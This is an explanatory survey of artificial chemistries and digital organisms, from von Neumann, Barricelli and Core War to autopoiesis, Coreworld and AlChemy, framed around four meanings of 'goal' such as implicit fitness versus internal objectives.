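# Artificial chemistries and digital organisms as a testbed for emergent goals: history and main models

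## What an artificial chemistry is, and four things "goal" can mean in one

An artificial chemistry is an invented world, nearly always a computer program, in which simple objects meet and change one another by fixed rules, much as molecules do in a flask. The objects may be numbers, strings of letters, mathematical functions or short programs, and they seldom stand for real molecules. The field grew out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in media other than carbon chemistry. Its researchers were first interested in the origin of life, and wanted to know what a mixture of lifeless parts would do if left to react for a long time. Some of these worlds contain programs, called digital organisms, that copy themselves with errors and so evolve.

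The designer of an artificial chemistry writes the rules, starts the run and watches, but doesn't have to specify what the system should achieve. Yet people who watch these runs soon start to describe them in terms of purpose, saying that a program wants memory or that a mixture is trying to settle down. Whether such descriptions are accurate depends on what "goal" means, and the word is used in at least four ways. A chemistry small enough to work through on paper can show how most of them differ.

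### Objects, rules and a procedure

Every artificial chemistry has three parts: a set of objects, a set of rules for their reactions, and a procedure that decides which objects meet. The whole population of objects in one run is called the soup. The rules look like chemical equations, with the ingredients on the left and the products on the right. The procedure covers nearly everything else a programmer must decide before running the system, and it can vary widely. Misra (2009), in *Thoughts on an Unified Framework for Artificial Chemistries*, mentions differential equations, which track only the amount of each kind of object, and programs that simulate each collision.

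These choices can matter as much as the rules. *First Steps towards Categorical Algebraic Artificial Chemistry* (Pratt-Johns, St. Clere Smithe and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version of AlChemy, a chemistry whose objects are functions. Each step picks two objects at random, adds the product of their reaction to the soup, and removes one object at random to keep the total constant. The removal is separate from the rules for how functions react, but it limits the space in the soup, so an object that the soup keeps producing will last longer than one it produces once.

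Most of the early models are well stirred, meaning that any object can meet any other, so they have no inside or outside for a membrane to divide. A spatial chemistry gives each object a place and lets it react only with its neighbours. Misra describes one in which the objects sit at the corners of a flat network of triangles and react along the edges. Clusters form whose members do not react with the objects next to them, and a cluster that cuts the network in two acts as a membrane. Some regions later maintain their own membranes.

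Artificial chemistries also differ in how the designer specifies the rules. In an explicit chemistry, the designer lists every reaction in advance, such as "A and B make C", so only the amounts of each object can be surprising. The designer can instead give a formula that determines what each reaction makes. Pratt-Johns and colleagues give the example of strings that join end to end. "ab" and "ba" make "abba", which can join another string, and one line of code covers infinitely many reactions. A chemistry is constructive when its reactions make objects that nobody listed beforehand. Using a formula does not guarantee this, because adding hours on a clock face, for example, always gives one of the same twelve hours. A constructive chemistry is the place to look for something goal-like that no designer put there.

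### A soup of numbers

The prime-number chemistry is one of the simplest constructive chemistries. Its objects are whole numbers greater than 1. When two different numbers a and b meet and a divides b, b becomes b/a and a stays the same. Otherwise, neither changes. The procedure repeatedly picks two numbers at random, applies the rule and puts both back.

Take a soup of five numbers: 2, 6, 12, 5, 35. Leaving out the collisions that have no effect, such as 5 with 12, one possible history runs like this:

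1. 2 meets 6, and 6 becomes 3. The soup is now 2, 3, 12, 5, 35.
2. 5 meets 35, and 35 becomes 7. The soup is now 2, 3, 12, 5, 7.
3. 2 meets 12, and 12 becomes 6. The soup is now 2, 3, 6, 5, 7.
4. 3 meets 6, and 6 becomes 2. The soup is now 2, 3, 2, 5, 7.

All five numbers are prime, and no further reaction is possible. If the last 6 had met the 2 instead of the 3, it would have become 3, and the soup would have ended as 2, 3, 3, 5, 7. These are the only two possible endings from this start, whatever the order of collisions. The reactions produced the 3 and the 7, which were not in the soup at the beginning.

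The reactions must eventually stop because each one divides the product of all the numbers in the soup by some a, which is at least 2, and that product can never fall below 1. The product starts at 25,200, and in the history above the reactions stop when it reaches 420.

*The Number Chemistry Example*, part of the documentation for the teaching package PyCellChemistry, does the same on a larger scale, with 100 random numbers between 2 and 1,000 and 10,000 collisions. The count of primes rises, the variety of numbers falls, and eventually, according to the documentation, only primes "survive". The rule doesn't guarantee that outcome. A soup of 4 and 9 will never contain a prime, because neither number divides the other. In the larger soup, 961 is 31 times 31, so it stays whole unless a 31 appears. The rule guarantees only that the soup stops changing once no number in it divides a different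 one. In a large random soup, small primes appear early and break up most of the other numbers, so the final state tends to be mostly prime.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, described this kind of settling in general terms. In a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reprints, he argues that most states of a system are not resting states, so a system that comes to rest goes from a large number of states to a small number, leaving some and staying in others. Ashby called this selection: "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection." On this view, the number soup performs selection even though nothing in it makes choices. The notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* points out that Ashby overstated the case, since some chaotic systems wander through practically all their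 possible states and never settle. The number soup does settle, but it selects only in a weak sense, because the selection happens once and then stops.

### Programs that copy themselves

Ashby thought that forms whose presence leads to more of the same form are especially resistant to disturbance, because if one is destroyed, others remain. Digital organisms are forms of this kind.

A digital organism is a program that copies itself into another stretch of memory when a simulated computer runs it. Copying occasionally introduces a wrong instruction, and the system may also alter stored instructions at random. Most of these mutations are harmful. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, held that virtually none of the possible programs in ordinary machine languages work, so almost any random change produces a program that doesn't. He therefore invented a virtual computer with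 a language in which programs are more likely to still work after a mutation. A mutated program that can still copy itself passes the change to its offspring, which gives selection variation to act on.

Selection then needs only a shortage of memory. Suppose a program takes 800 steps to copy itself, and a mutation produces a variant that takes 400. The computer runs every program for the same number of steps. Starting with one of each, after 4,000 steps the slow program has doubled five times, to 32 copies, and the fast one has doubled ten times, to 1,024. The slow kind is now about 3 per cent of the population. Memory is finite, so the system eventually has to delete programs. If deletion falls evenly on both kinds, the slow kind will keep losing share until it disappears, even though no code explicitly rewards speed.

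Much of what is called artificial evolution works differently. In a genetic algorithm, a standard method for finding good solutions to a problem, the designer writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. The computer copies the best candidates with small changes and discards the rest. Ray emphasized that the candidates don't copy themselves; they are data that the simulator copies if they pass. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, adds that such a population climbs towards a fitness peak that was there from the start and generally stays on it.

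Even when the target moves, the experimenter may still have set the goal. In Taylor's example, Hillis evolved number-sorting programs together with the lists of numbers used to test them. Programs scored by sorting the lists correctly and lists scored by making the programs fail, so each side kept making the task harder for the other. This produced better sorting programs than Hillis got with a fixed set of tests, but he had still set the rules by which both sides scored.

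Taylor argues that where organisms compete only for limited memory and processor time, success has no fixed standard and depends on which other organisms are present. A program that does well among slow copiers may do badly once its neighbours have evolved to exploit it. Real systems can combine the two arrangements. Tierra, Ray's system, ran evolution with no stated objective. In Avida, which followed it, the organisms also copy themselves, but the experimenters reward certain tasks.

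### Four senses of "goal"

An observer could say that the soup whose five numbers ended up prime seeks primes, and this description correctly predicts that soup's end state. This is an apparent goal, an end state that an observer finds useful for describing a system, whatever goes on inside it. No object in the soup represents the end state, and the rule refers only to division, not to primality. PyCellChemistry's program does count primes, but only to draw a graph, and the count doesn't affect any reaction. Other descriptions fit equally well, such as that the soup is trying to shrink its product, or that it is looking for a state in which no number divides another. The choice of description matters for the soup of 4 and 9, which follows the same rule: it has permanently failed if the goal is primes, but had succeeded before the first collision if the goal is a state in which no number divides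 another.

Now suppose that a programmer runs fifty number soups side by side, counts the primes in each after every thousand collisions, deletes the twenty-five soups with the fewest and duplicates the others. This system has a stated objective, a criterion that the designer wrote into the code and rewards. If the code counted even numbers instead, different soups would survive and be copied. But the objective is in the program that sorts the soups, and the numbers themselves are the same as before.

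People can also aim at a result without writing down a score. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) reports a way to steer AlChemy towards chosen functions, such as addition, by using features the chemistry already has, with no explicit external fitness function. Addition was still the experimenters' target, so the lack of a scoring formula does not prove that nobody aimed at a result.

The number soup can illustrate implicit fitness if the procedure also occasionally copies a random number, sometimes adding one by mistake, and removes another random number to keep the total at 100. Nobody counts primes any more. A number that others in the soup can divide tends to turn into something else and leave fewer copies of its kind, so a number that its neighbours cannot divide has an advantage. That advantage is implicit fitness, which is whatever makes a lineage persist and spread when no objective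 is stated. It is relative in the way Taylor describes. While the soup contains no 3, 9 has the same advantage as 7, but it loses that advantage once a 3 arrives. An observer can identify implicit fitness by looking at which lineages last, without having to suppose that a 7 contains anything that favours 7s.

The last sense, an internal objective, is a mechanism inside an organism that ranks outcomes and steers its behaviour by the ranking. A conventional chess program, for example, scores each position it might reach and plays towards the highest score. A digital organism could in principle store a value for each course of action open to it and follow the one with the largest value. Changing which value was largest would change what the organism did, even if the new behaviour ruined its chances of leaving offspring. An internal objective can therefore conflict with implicit fitness, which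 is the main reason to distinguish the two.

Ashby supposed that selection would build something close to this. He argued that where disturbances change from one generation to the next, the most resistant forms are those born with a mechanism through which they learn from the environment how to regulate. He called these the learning organisms. This is a reason to expect such mechanisms in the right conditions, but it does not show that any particular digital world has those conditions. A mechanism that regulates also need not contain a ranking of outcomes.

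Only an internal objective can count as an intrinsic objective, and only if it arose from the system's own history or organisation. Stored values that began as a mutation and spread because their carriers left more offspring would qualify, but the chess program's scores do not, because a programmer wrote them. Of the other three senses, implicit fitness comes closest because no designer wrote it, but it is a fact about which lineages last and need not be present in any organism. Telling a real ranking from a fixed habit is harder, and philosophers have proposed rival tests.

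The field's vocabulary makes these meanings easy to confuse. Ray complained that under artificial selection organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions", which makes implicit fitness sound like something an organism designs for itself. Taylor calls competition for limited resources "intrinsic" selection, meaning that the selection arises within the system and not from a designer's formula, but a reader could take the term to mean that the organisms have objectives of their own.

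In ordinary cases, all four senses can fit the same behaviour. If a program copies itself quickly, "it is trying to make copies" may be a convenient description of its behaviour, a report of what the experimenter rewards, a loose way of saying that fast copiers have crowded out slow ones, or a claim about a ranking inside the program. Watching it copy will not show which sense applies. One would have to inspect the program's internals, or put it in an environment where copying conflicts with whatever it might rank highly.

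## Self-copying and self-maintaining patterns before 1990

The American computer scientist Christopher Langton coined the term "artificial life" in 1986. By then, researchers had been designing self-copying patterns for nearly forty years, first on paper and then in computers. Most wanted to know whether a machine could reproduce and whether its descendants could become more complex than it was. A few studied how a mixture of parts could hold itself together without reproducing.

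### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann began working on self-replication in the 1940s. According to *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), he wanted to understand how a physical system could become more complex over time, and he looked for a definition of self-replication that would exclude simple cases such as a growing crystal. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, give the similar case of red dye, which spreads through water but which nobody would call an organism. Von Neumann therefore designed a universal constructor, a machine that could build any machine, including itself, from a description.

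The offspring also needs the description, or it cannot reproduce. Suppose describing the machine takes 1,000 symbols on a tape. If the description has to cover everything the offspring will contain, it must also describe those 1,000 symbols, which takes more symbols that must be described as well, and so on, so the tape would have to be infinitely long. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) connects this problem with the paradoxes of self-reference.

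Von Neumann avoided the regress by using a tape that describes the machine but not the tape. The machine has a constructor, a copier and a controller, whose roles *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Reproduction goes like this:

1. The controller gives the tape to the constructor, which follows it as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller out of loose parts.
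2. The controller gives the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it without interpreting it.
3. The controller attaches the second tape to the new machine and releases it.

The offspring now has everything the parent had. The parent used the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. The copier can copy any tape, so it needs no description of this particular one, just as a photocopier can copy a page showing the photocopier's own plans.

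Self-reproduction requires both a constructor and a copier. As *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains, a constructor can build its own double, but the double has no description and cannot reproduce until someone supplies one. A copier duplicates any description it receives, but the description does none of the copying. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) combines the two in a program of only 27 instructions that runs on a network of simple artificial neurons. Twenty instructions decode a recipe, one rewinds the tape, and six copy the recipe. Every later generation is identical to the first.

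Exact copying doesn't explain how machines could become more complex, so von Neumann added another machine that plays no part in reproduction, as *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (2023) recounts. An error in the tape's description of the constructor would probably leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but an error in the description of the added machine changes only that machine. Later generations inherit the change because the copier duplicates the tape, error included. Living cells also use their genetic material in two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring. Cotler and colleagues point out that von Neumann made this distinction before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

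Von Neumann worked out the design in detail for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state in step, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes* reports that each cell had 29 possible states, the constructor occupied several thousand cells, and a separate line of cells served as the tape. The computers of von Neumann's time could not run the design, so his account of how such machines could evolve was not tested by experiment in his lifetime. Programmers have since run the design, but the same paper estimates that one copy would take many weeks on a modern computer.

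Nothing in the automaton favours reproduction. The constructor builds whatever machine the tape describes, and it builds itself only because von Neumann chose a tape that describes the constructor.

The rules of the world also have to permit copying, and a cellular automaton that can carry out arbitrary computations may still not support self-replicators. Cotler and colleagues built one in which each computing element can compute anything a computer can, but stops as soon as it comes close to another element or enters a cell that another has marked. No pattern of the non-trivial kind they define can spread copies of itself in this automaton.

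### Barricelli's numerical organisms

Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian mathematician, ran the experiments that von Neumann could not. He began in 1953, using the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann was based. He filled its memory with numbers drawn from shuffled playing cards, according to Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life*. Taylor and Bianchi (2026), in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, believe his 1954 paper was the first publication to describe experiments in artificial life. The 1954 paper appeared in Italian, in a journal that closed in 1964, and had little influence on the later field. An English translation came out in October 2026.

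Barricelli thought that reproduction, mutation and selection were not enough to start a process like biological evolution. As he pointed out in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), a rule can make numbers reproduce and mutate, but they will never become anything more complex than numbers. He supposed that complex organisms arose when simple self-reproducing things came to depend on one another, a theory known as symbiogenesis. To test it, he wrote a rule under which a number could reproduce only with the help of a different number.

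The numbers stand in a row of squares, and each generation is a new row. A number n moves n squares, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. If its new square held a different number m in the old row, a second n also appears m squares from where the first one started. The same check then applies to the second n. Suppose the row contains only a 4 in square 10 and a −3 in square 14:

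1. The 4 moves to square 14. The −3 stood there, so a second 4 appears three squares to the left of square 10, in square 7. The −3 moves to square 11. The row now holds 4, −3 and 4, in squares 7, 11 and 14.
2. The 4 in square 7 moves to square 11, where the −3 stood, so another 4 appears in square 4. The −3 moves to square 8, and the 4 in square 14 moves to square 18. The row now holds 4, −3, 4 and 4, in squares 4, 8, 11 and 18.

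The 4s keep multiplying because one of them is always four squares to the left of the −3. A 4 on its own would only slide to the right.

A collision rule applies when numbers arrive at the same square. In the simplest version, the square is left empty if two numbers differ and holds a single copy if they are equal. Under these rules, a row containing 5, 1 and −3 settled within a few generations into a repeating pattern: 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty. Barricelli called such patterns symbioorganisms.

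These rules cannproduce a new number, so Barricelli changed the collision rule to allow mutation. In one version, a collision below an empty square creates a number equal to the distance between the nearest numbers on either side of that square. The new number is positive if those two have the same sign and negative if they don't. The state of the row fully determines these mutations, but Barricelli reported comparable results from earlier trials with random ones.

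He then started a row by tossing two coins for each square, writing 1 for two heads, −1 for two tails and nothing for one of each. Several organisms formed. One of them (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, empty) could not reproduce completely when he placed it alone in a row, and it lost its numbers one by one until none remained. When he placed it next to another organism from the same run (1, −1), it reproduced normally while the other gradually disappeared. Barricelli called the first a parasite and the second its host. Parasites were common and often ended his experiments by destroying a host species and then dying out themselves.

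Some organisms also recovered from damage. Barricelli randomly deleted a large share of the numbers in a group of about five neighbouring organisms, and the original pattern returned within a few generations. None of the damaged organisms could have recovered alone. The shift-and-copy rule alone produced this recovery, although it looks like an organism trying to restore itself. Barricelli never measured how reliable the recovery was. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) reimplements his system and proposes measuring this reliability by sending a stray number into an organism from different distances and counting how often the organism survives.

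The larger Princeton runs used rows of 512 numbers and lasted more than 5,000 generations. At first, one simple organism would fill the row within a few hundred generations, collisions would stop producing mutations, and nothing would change again. Barricelli overcame this by using different mutation rules in different parts of the row and by exchanging segments between parallel runs. He admitted that he did not fully understand why this worked and that later attempts with other combinations of rules were more likely to fail than succeed.

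To check whether evolution had improved the organisms, Barricelli put one from generation 1,800 beside one from generation 5,000, under the rules in which both had evolved. By generation 27 of the contest, the later organism had filled the whole row. From results like this, he concluded that an organism's numbers amount to "a coded survival strategy program". The contest measured implicit fitness, and the later organism had no internal objective. Barricelli warned readers that his biological terms stood for mathematical concepts.

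Barricelli's experiments are also weaker evidence for symbiogenesis than the variety of organisms suggests. His rule allowed a number to reproduce only in the presence of different numbers, so any successful pattern had to be a partnership. He didn't specify which partnerships would form, or that some would be parasites on others.

He later gave his organisms a task. Ashford and colleagues quote his reason, that the genes needed "some toy bricks to play with". When two organisms competed to reproduce in the same place, a program interpreted their numbers as strategies for Tac Tix, a two-player game of removing counters from a board, and the winner got the place. The quality of play improved slightly but significantly over 2,300 generations. Although winning at Tac Tix was a stated objective, a parasite spread through the population without learning to play well. It depended on its host's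 strategy to win games and carry the infection to new hosts.

### Darwin, Core War and Langton's loop

Self-copying programs in ordinary computer code began with Darwin, a game that Victor Vyssotsky, Douglas McIlroy and Robert Morris wrote at Bell Labs in 1961. Rival programs shared a computer's memory and tried to find and kill one another. The smallest program that could reproduce, locate enemies and kill them had about 30 instructions. McIlroy wrote a 15-instruction program that could kill but not reproduce. It was practically unkillable because the rules let each program protect up to 20 of its instructions.

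Morris's 44-instruction program ended the contest by beating every other program. After finding the start of an enemy, it probed a short distance further on and remembered which distance had worked. Its copies started with that distance, so separate lines of copies became specialised against different enemies. This is a limited form of inherited change, because Morris had decided in advance which number could vary and what it would do.

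Core War, which A. K. Dewdney presented in *Scientific American* in 1984, applied the same idea to programs written in a simple language called Redcode and run on a simulated computer. The programs take turns running one instruction each, and a program loses when it has nothing left that it can run. One of the simplest, the Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself into the next place in memory. The computer then runs the copy, which does the same, so the Imp moves through the whole memory. Copying rapidly turned out to be a good way to win because it left opponents less room.

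Material from James Madison University groups Core War programs with computer viruses and worms as programs that can replicate but do not evolve. In the standard game, copying introduces no errors, and new versions come from the players. Random errors alone might not have done much to help the programs evolve, because Ray found ordinary machine code brittle. The players also supplied the aim, so a program that filled the memory did so because its author wanted to win.

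In the same year, Langton designed a self-copying loop in a cellular automaton. He dropped von Neumann's requirement for a universal constructor, because a bacterium can reproduce without being able to build every possible machine. The loop needs eight cell states instead of von Neumann's 29, starts with 86 cells and makes its first copy in 151 steps.

The loop is a closed channel with an arm sticking out of it, and a short series of signals circulates inside. Where the arm leaves the loop, each passing signal splits in two. One copy continues round the loop, and the other travels to the tip of the arm, where it makes the arm grow or turn left. After four circuits, the arm has formed four sides and closes on itself, with a copy of the signals inside. The new loop then separates and grows an arm of its own. The signals serve as data where they split and as instructions at the tip, just as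 von Neumann's tape was data for the copier and instructions for the constructor.

As the loops multiply, those in the middle run out of room, lose their signals and remain as empty shells, while those at the edge continue to copy. Cotler and colleagues count the loop as non-trivial self-replication, because each copy repeats the same changing pattern and the number of copies has no limit. But the fixed rule copies the signals perfectly, so all the loops are alike and selection has no variation to act on.

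### Self-maintenance without copying

In 1974, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, with their colleague Ricardo Uribe, published a model of a system that maintains itself but does not reproduce. They argued that reproduction could not define life, since a thing must exist as a unit before it can reproduce. Their criterion for life was autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a system's processes make the components that carry on those processes, and those components also form the boundary between the system and its surroundings.

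The model is a small spatial chemistry on a grid. Most squares hold substrate particles, which move at random, and one holds a catalyst. It has three reactions:

- **Production:** when two substrate particles are next to the catalyst, they combine into a link.
- **Bonding:** a link can join up to two others, so links form chains.
- **Decay:** any link can break down at random into two substrate particles.

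Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but the catalyst and the links cannot. If a chain happens to close around the catalyst, it becomes a membrane. Substrate keeps entering, and the catalyst turns it into more links, which stay trapped inside. When a link in the membrane decays, a loose link from inside can drift into the gap and bond with the broken ends.

The repair depends on a rule that the 1974 paper did not mention, as well as on the three reactions it described. When Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt the model in 1997, they found that loose links inside the membrane tended to bond with one another and could then no longer move to fill a gap. The original program had contained an extra rule that stopped links near the membrane from bonding too soon. With that rule restored, the membrane repaired itself again.

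To explain how a self-sustaining chemistry could arise, the biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed in 1971 that life might have started without a molecule that copied itself. *Autocatalytic Sets of Proteins* (1986) develops the idea. Kauffman argued that a sufficiently varied mixture should contain an autocatalytic set, in which each molecule's formation is sped up by some member of the set. Given a supply of simple ingredients, the set can keep making its own members even if none of them copies itself.

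The argument depends on counting. Consider strings of two letters, up to a maximum length M. There are 2^(M+1) − 2 of them. A string of length L can form from two shorter strings in L − 1 ways, depending on where they join, so the number of reactions grows faster than the number of strings. Now suppose that any given string has a one-in-a-million chance of catalysing any given reaction:

| Maximum length | Strings | Joining reactions | Average catalysts per reaction |
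|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2,046 | 16,388 | 0.002 |
| 19 | 1,048,574 | 17,825,796 | 1.05 |

With a maximum string length of 10, only about 34 reactions have a catalyst, too few to form a self-sustaining set. With a maximum of 19, about two-thirds of the reactions have at least one catalyst. For example, a string of length 19 can form in 18 ways, of which about 12 have a catalyst. All the catalysts are strings in the mixture. At some maximum length between 10 and 19, the catalysed reactions join into a network that can produce its own catalysts from the shortest strings.

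The weak point in Kauffman's argument is the fixed chance of one in a million, which implies that the average string catalyses 0.016 reactions in the smaller mixture and nearly 18 in the larger one. The chemist Shneior Lifson objected in 1997 that the result depends mostly on this assumption. In 2004, Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel tested a much weaker assumption and found that autocatalytic sets still appear if the number of reactions each molecule catalyses rises only in proportion to the maximum string length. That answers much of Lifson's objection, though real molecules may not catalyse even that many reactions. Kauffman's counting also ignores reaction speeds. A set can have all the catalysts it needs and still disappear because its members break down faster than they form.

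### Making copies or continuing to exist

These pre-1990 models illustrate two purposes that a system could have without a designer giving it one. For Barricelli's organisms, the natural purpose to ascribe is making copies, since the patterns that made more copies took over the row. For the 1974 membrane, it is continuing to exist. The membrane has no offspring or rivals, but it can fail if its links decay faster than the catalyst replaces them. Its viability is the range of conditions in which it lasts.

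Self-copying and self-maintenance can conflict. Barricelli's parasite copied itself quickly, but this destroyed the host it needed to continue. A membrane that lasted for a million steps would leave no descendants. Autocatalytic sets are harder to classify because they persist by making more of their own members, and a set that splits in two might continue in both halves.

Neither answer requires an internal objective. A loose link fills a gap in the membrane because it drifts there, and nothing in the model detects the gap. Maturana and Varela originally thought that purpose belonged to an observer's description of a living system and played no part in how the system worked. Later theories instead grounded goals in self-maintenance.

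## AlChemy and Coreworld: chemistries with no planted replicator

Barricelli's rule made his numbers reproduce, and Langton designed his loop cell by cell. Around 1990, two groups started from random material instead, to see whether self-copying or self-maintenance would appear without anyone designing it. Coreworld put random machine instructions in a shared memory, while AlChemy, short for "algorithmic chemistry", had random functions collide to produce new functions.

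### Coreworld: random instructions in one memory

Coreworld was based on the game Core War. Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989), in *Core-Evolution*, kept the game's language but removed the players. They filled a ring-shaped memory with random instructions of ten kinds. A pointer marks an instruction the computer is about to run, then normally moves to the next address.

Three of the ten kinds of instruction explain most of what happened. MOV copies an instruction from one address to another. SPL ("split") creates an extra pointer, so the computer runs instructions in two places at once. DAT destroys any pointer that reaches it. As Karonen explains in a guide to the language, addresses are relative to the current instruction, so a MOV that copies the instruction two places ahead works the same way anywhere in memory.

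Running an instruction also takes energy, a computing allowance stored at each address. An instruction runs only if the addresses around it hold at least one unit between them, and running it uses up that unit. Each address regains a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum. If an instruction can draw on eleven addresses and each regains 0.01 units per step, that neighbourhood can run one instruction about every nine steps. At 0.25 units per step, a value the researchers used in one of their richer runs, it can run nearly three instructions every step. They called the poor settings deserts and the rich ones jungles, and found nothing they considered viable in the deserts.

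The system also contains noise. MOV sometimes replaces the instruction it copies with a random one, and new pointers appear at random so that activity never stops for good.

A random memory often stabilized when left undisturbed. Some instructions send a pointer back to the same instruction, and a pointer that lands on one may stay there indefinitely. In one jungle run, 212 pointers out of a maximum of 220 were trapped this way after 435,000 steps. This is selection in Ashby's weak sense, because the pointers ended up in states that are easy to enter and hard to leave.

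Rasmussen and colleagues also tried planting a self-replicator. It had eight instructions and completed a cycle in 18 steps, but errors soon broke it. Every other program people had designed for the system, or for Core War, died out too. The planted program still affected the run because its remains included short loops that each kept copying some instruction. The researchers thought an uneven starting mix of instructions would have had the same effect.

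With the right settings, cooperative structures then came to dominate the memory. The best known are combinations of MOV and SPL, which often took over in the runs that Rasmussen's group published in 1990. A MOV can copy another MOV or an SPL, but the copy does nothing until a pointer reaches it. SPLs supply pointers but copy nothing, so the two sustain each other where they are closely mixed. An error in a patch of MOVs and SPLs leaves the rest of the patch running, whereas one error could stop the planted replicator, which needed its eight instructions to work in sequence.

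Nobody designed this partnership or rewarded it, so its success is a case of implicit fitness. But the language already had one instruction for copying and another for creating pointers, and the planted program's leftovers made copying loops much more common than they would have been by chance. Coreworld is therefore only partly a test of what random material does by itself. *Core-Evolution* also identifies an obstacle to further evolution, which is that nearly any mutation drastically changes what an instruction and its neighbours do, so small improvements are rare. *Computational Life* (2024) describes self-replicators that emerge from random code.

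### Functions as molecules

The biologists Walter Fontana and Leo Buss asked how self-maintaining organisations could arise. Evolutionary theory usually takes their existence for granted. Selection can explain why one kind of organism replaces another, but only once there are organisms. Fontana and Buss used functions as molecules because a function can act on another function and produce a third.

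AlChemy uses functions written in lambda calculus, a notation from mathematical logic in which everything is a function. The simplest is the identity, λx.x, which takes an input x and returns it. The function λx.λy.x takes two inputs, one after the other, and returns the first.

Applying a function to an input means deleting the first λ and its variable, then putting the input wherever that variable appeared. Applying λx.λy.x to the identity function, λz.z, gives λy.λz.z. The new function ignores its first input and returns its second. Variable names make no difference, so this is the same function as λx.λy.y.

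A collision applies one function to another and simplifies the result until no applications are left to carry out, which gives its normal form. Some expressions never reach a normal form. For example, when a function that applies its input to that same input is given itself, each simplification step returns the same expression. No general method can identify all such cases in advance, so AlChemy sets a fixed limit on the number of steps and treats any collision that exceeds it as having had no effect.

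Otherwise, the program adds the result to the soup without removing the two original functions, then deletes one function at random. The order of a collision matters because applying f to g usually gives a different result from applying g to f.

One family of functions is simple enough to follow on paper. Let A(i,j) be the function that takes i inputs and returns the j-th. The identity is A(1,1), and λx.λy.x is A(2,1). When A(i,j) collides with A(k,l), it takes A(k,l) as its first input, and there are two possibilities:

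- If j is greater than 1, the function will not return its first input, so A(k,l) disappears from the result. The function still needs i − 1 inputs, and the one it will return has moved up a place. The result is A(i−1, j−1).
- If j is 1, the function will return A(k,l), but only after taking and ignoring i − 1 more inputs. A(k,l) then takes k inputs of its own and returns the l-th. The result is A(i−1+k, i−1+l).

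Applying the identity to itself therefore gives A(1−1+1, 1−1+1), which is A(1,1) again. Applying it to any other A(k,l) gives A(k,l), so the identity copies whatever it acts on.

### Copiers, organisations and combinations

In the original experiments, Fontana and Buss found three levels of organisation. At level 0, functions that copy themselves take over, and the number of different functions in the soup falls towards one. Sometimes the copiers form a loop in which each helps reproduce the next.

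Fontana and Buss then banned copying by adding a filter that cancels any collision whose product is the same as one of the two colliding functions. This led to level 1, in which no function copies itself, but a set of functions keeps producing its own members. Such a set resembles the autocatalytic sets Kauffman proposed.

The A(i,j) family contains an example. Take the functions that have one more input than the position they return: A(2,1), A(3,2), A(4,3) and so on. Some of their collisions are:

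| Function | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A(2,1) | A(2,1) | A(3,2) |
| A(3,2) | A(3,2) | A(2,1) |
| A(2,1) | A(3,2) | A(4,3) |
| A(4,3) | A(2,1) | A(3,2) |

None of these collisions makes a copy, so the filter allows them all. In the first of the two rules above, the product has the same difference between i and j as the function that acted, and in the second, it has the same difference as the function acted upon. If the difference is 1 throughout the soup, it stays 1. The set is therefore closed, meaning that collisions between its members produce only members. Because other members can produce each member, the set can also sustain itself. It can never produce the identity, for which the difference is 0.

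A soup has room for only some of the set's infinitely many members, so a collision can produce a member that is currently missing, and random deletion can remove it again. Real level 1 organisations also gain and lose members this way, often without changing much in overall character.

At level 2, two level 1 organisations coexist in the same soup. Collisions between them produce additional functions, called glue, that neither organisation produces alone.

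Fontana and Buss (1993), in *What Would Be Conserved If "The Tape Were Played Twice"?*, argued that all three outcomes are generic in this kind of chemistry and should reappear if history ran again. Copiers would arise, self-maintaining organisations would arise if copying were inhibited, and established organisations could combine.

### The 2024 re-run

Three decades later, Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Self Organization in Computation & Chemistry* by running the original program, with small repairs, on modern computers. They ran enough soups to count how often each outcome occurred, whereas the earlier work had concentrated on a few examples.

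For level 0, they ran 1,000 soups of 1,000 functions each, with copying allowed. They added 100 random functions after every million collisions, five times in all. Many soups ended with only a few kinds of function, as expected. Others settled at tens or hundreds of kinds and stayed diverse despite the additions, including one that held steady at about 380. Complex organisations could apparently form without the ban on copying.

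Mathis and colleagues tested whether these soups had survived only because no identity function had happened to appear in them. They took the final states of 50 runs, replaced part of each with identity functions and ran them for another million collisions. Replacing half the functions did not make the soups collapse into nothing but identities, and replacing 90 per cent destroyed only a minority of them. Even when a single other function remained among 999 identities, the soup often took a long time to collapse.

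The explanation lies in the order of collisions. An identity copies the function it acts on, so it makes another identity only when it acts on an identity. Suppose identities make up 90 per cent of the soup:

- In about 81 per cent of collisions, an identity acts on an identity and produces an identity.
- In about 9 per cent, an identity acts on some other function and copies that function.
- In about 9 per cent, some other function acts on an identity, with a result that depends on the function.
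- In the remaining 1 per cent, neither is an identity.

Random deletion removes an identity about 90 per cent of the time, so identities keep their share of the soup only if almost every collision of the third kind also produces one. The identity is a perfect copier, but in a mixed soup most of what it does fails to increase its own numbers.

In this experiment, a soup "survived" if anything other than identity functions remained. The soups resisted collapse into ident

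functions, but after a large replacement the surviving organisation often bore little resemblance to the original.

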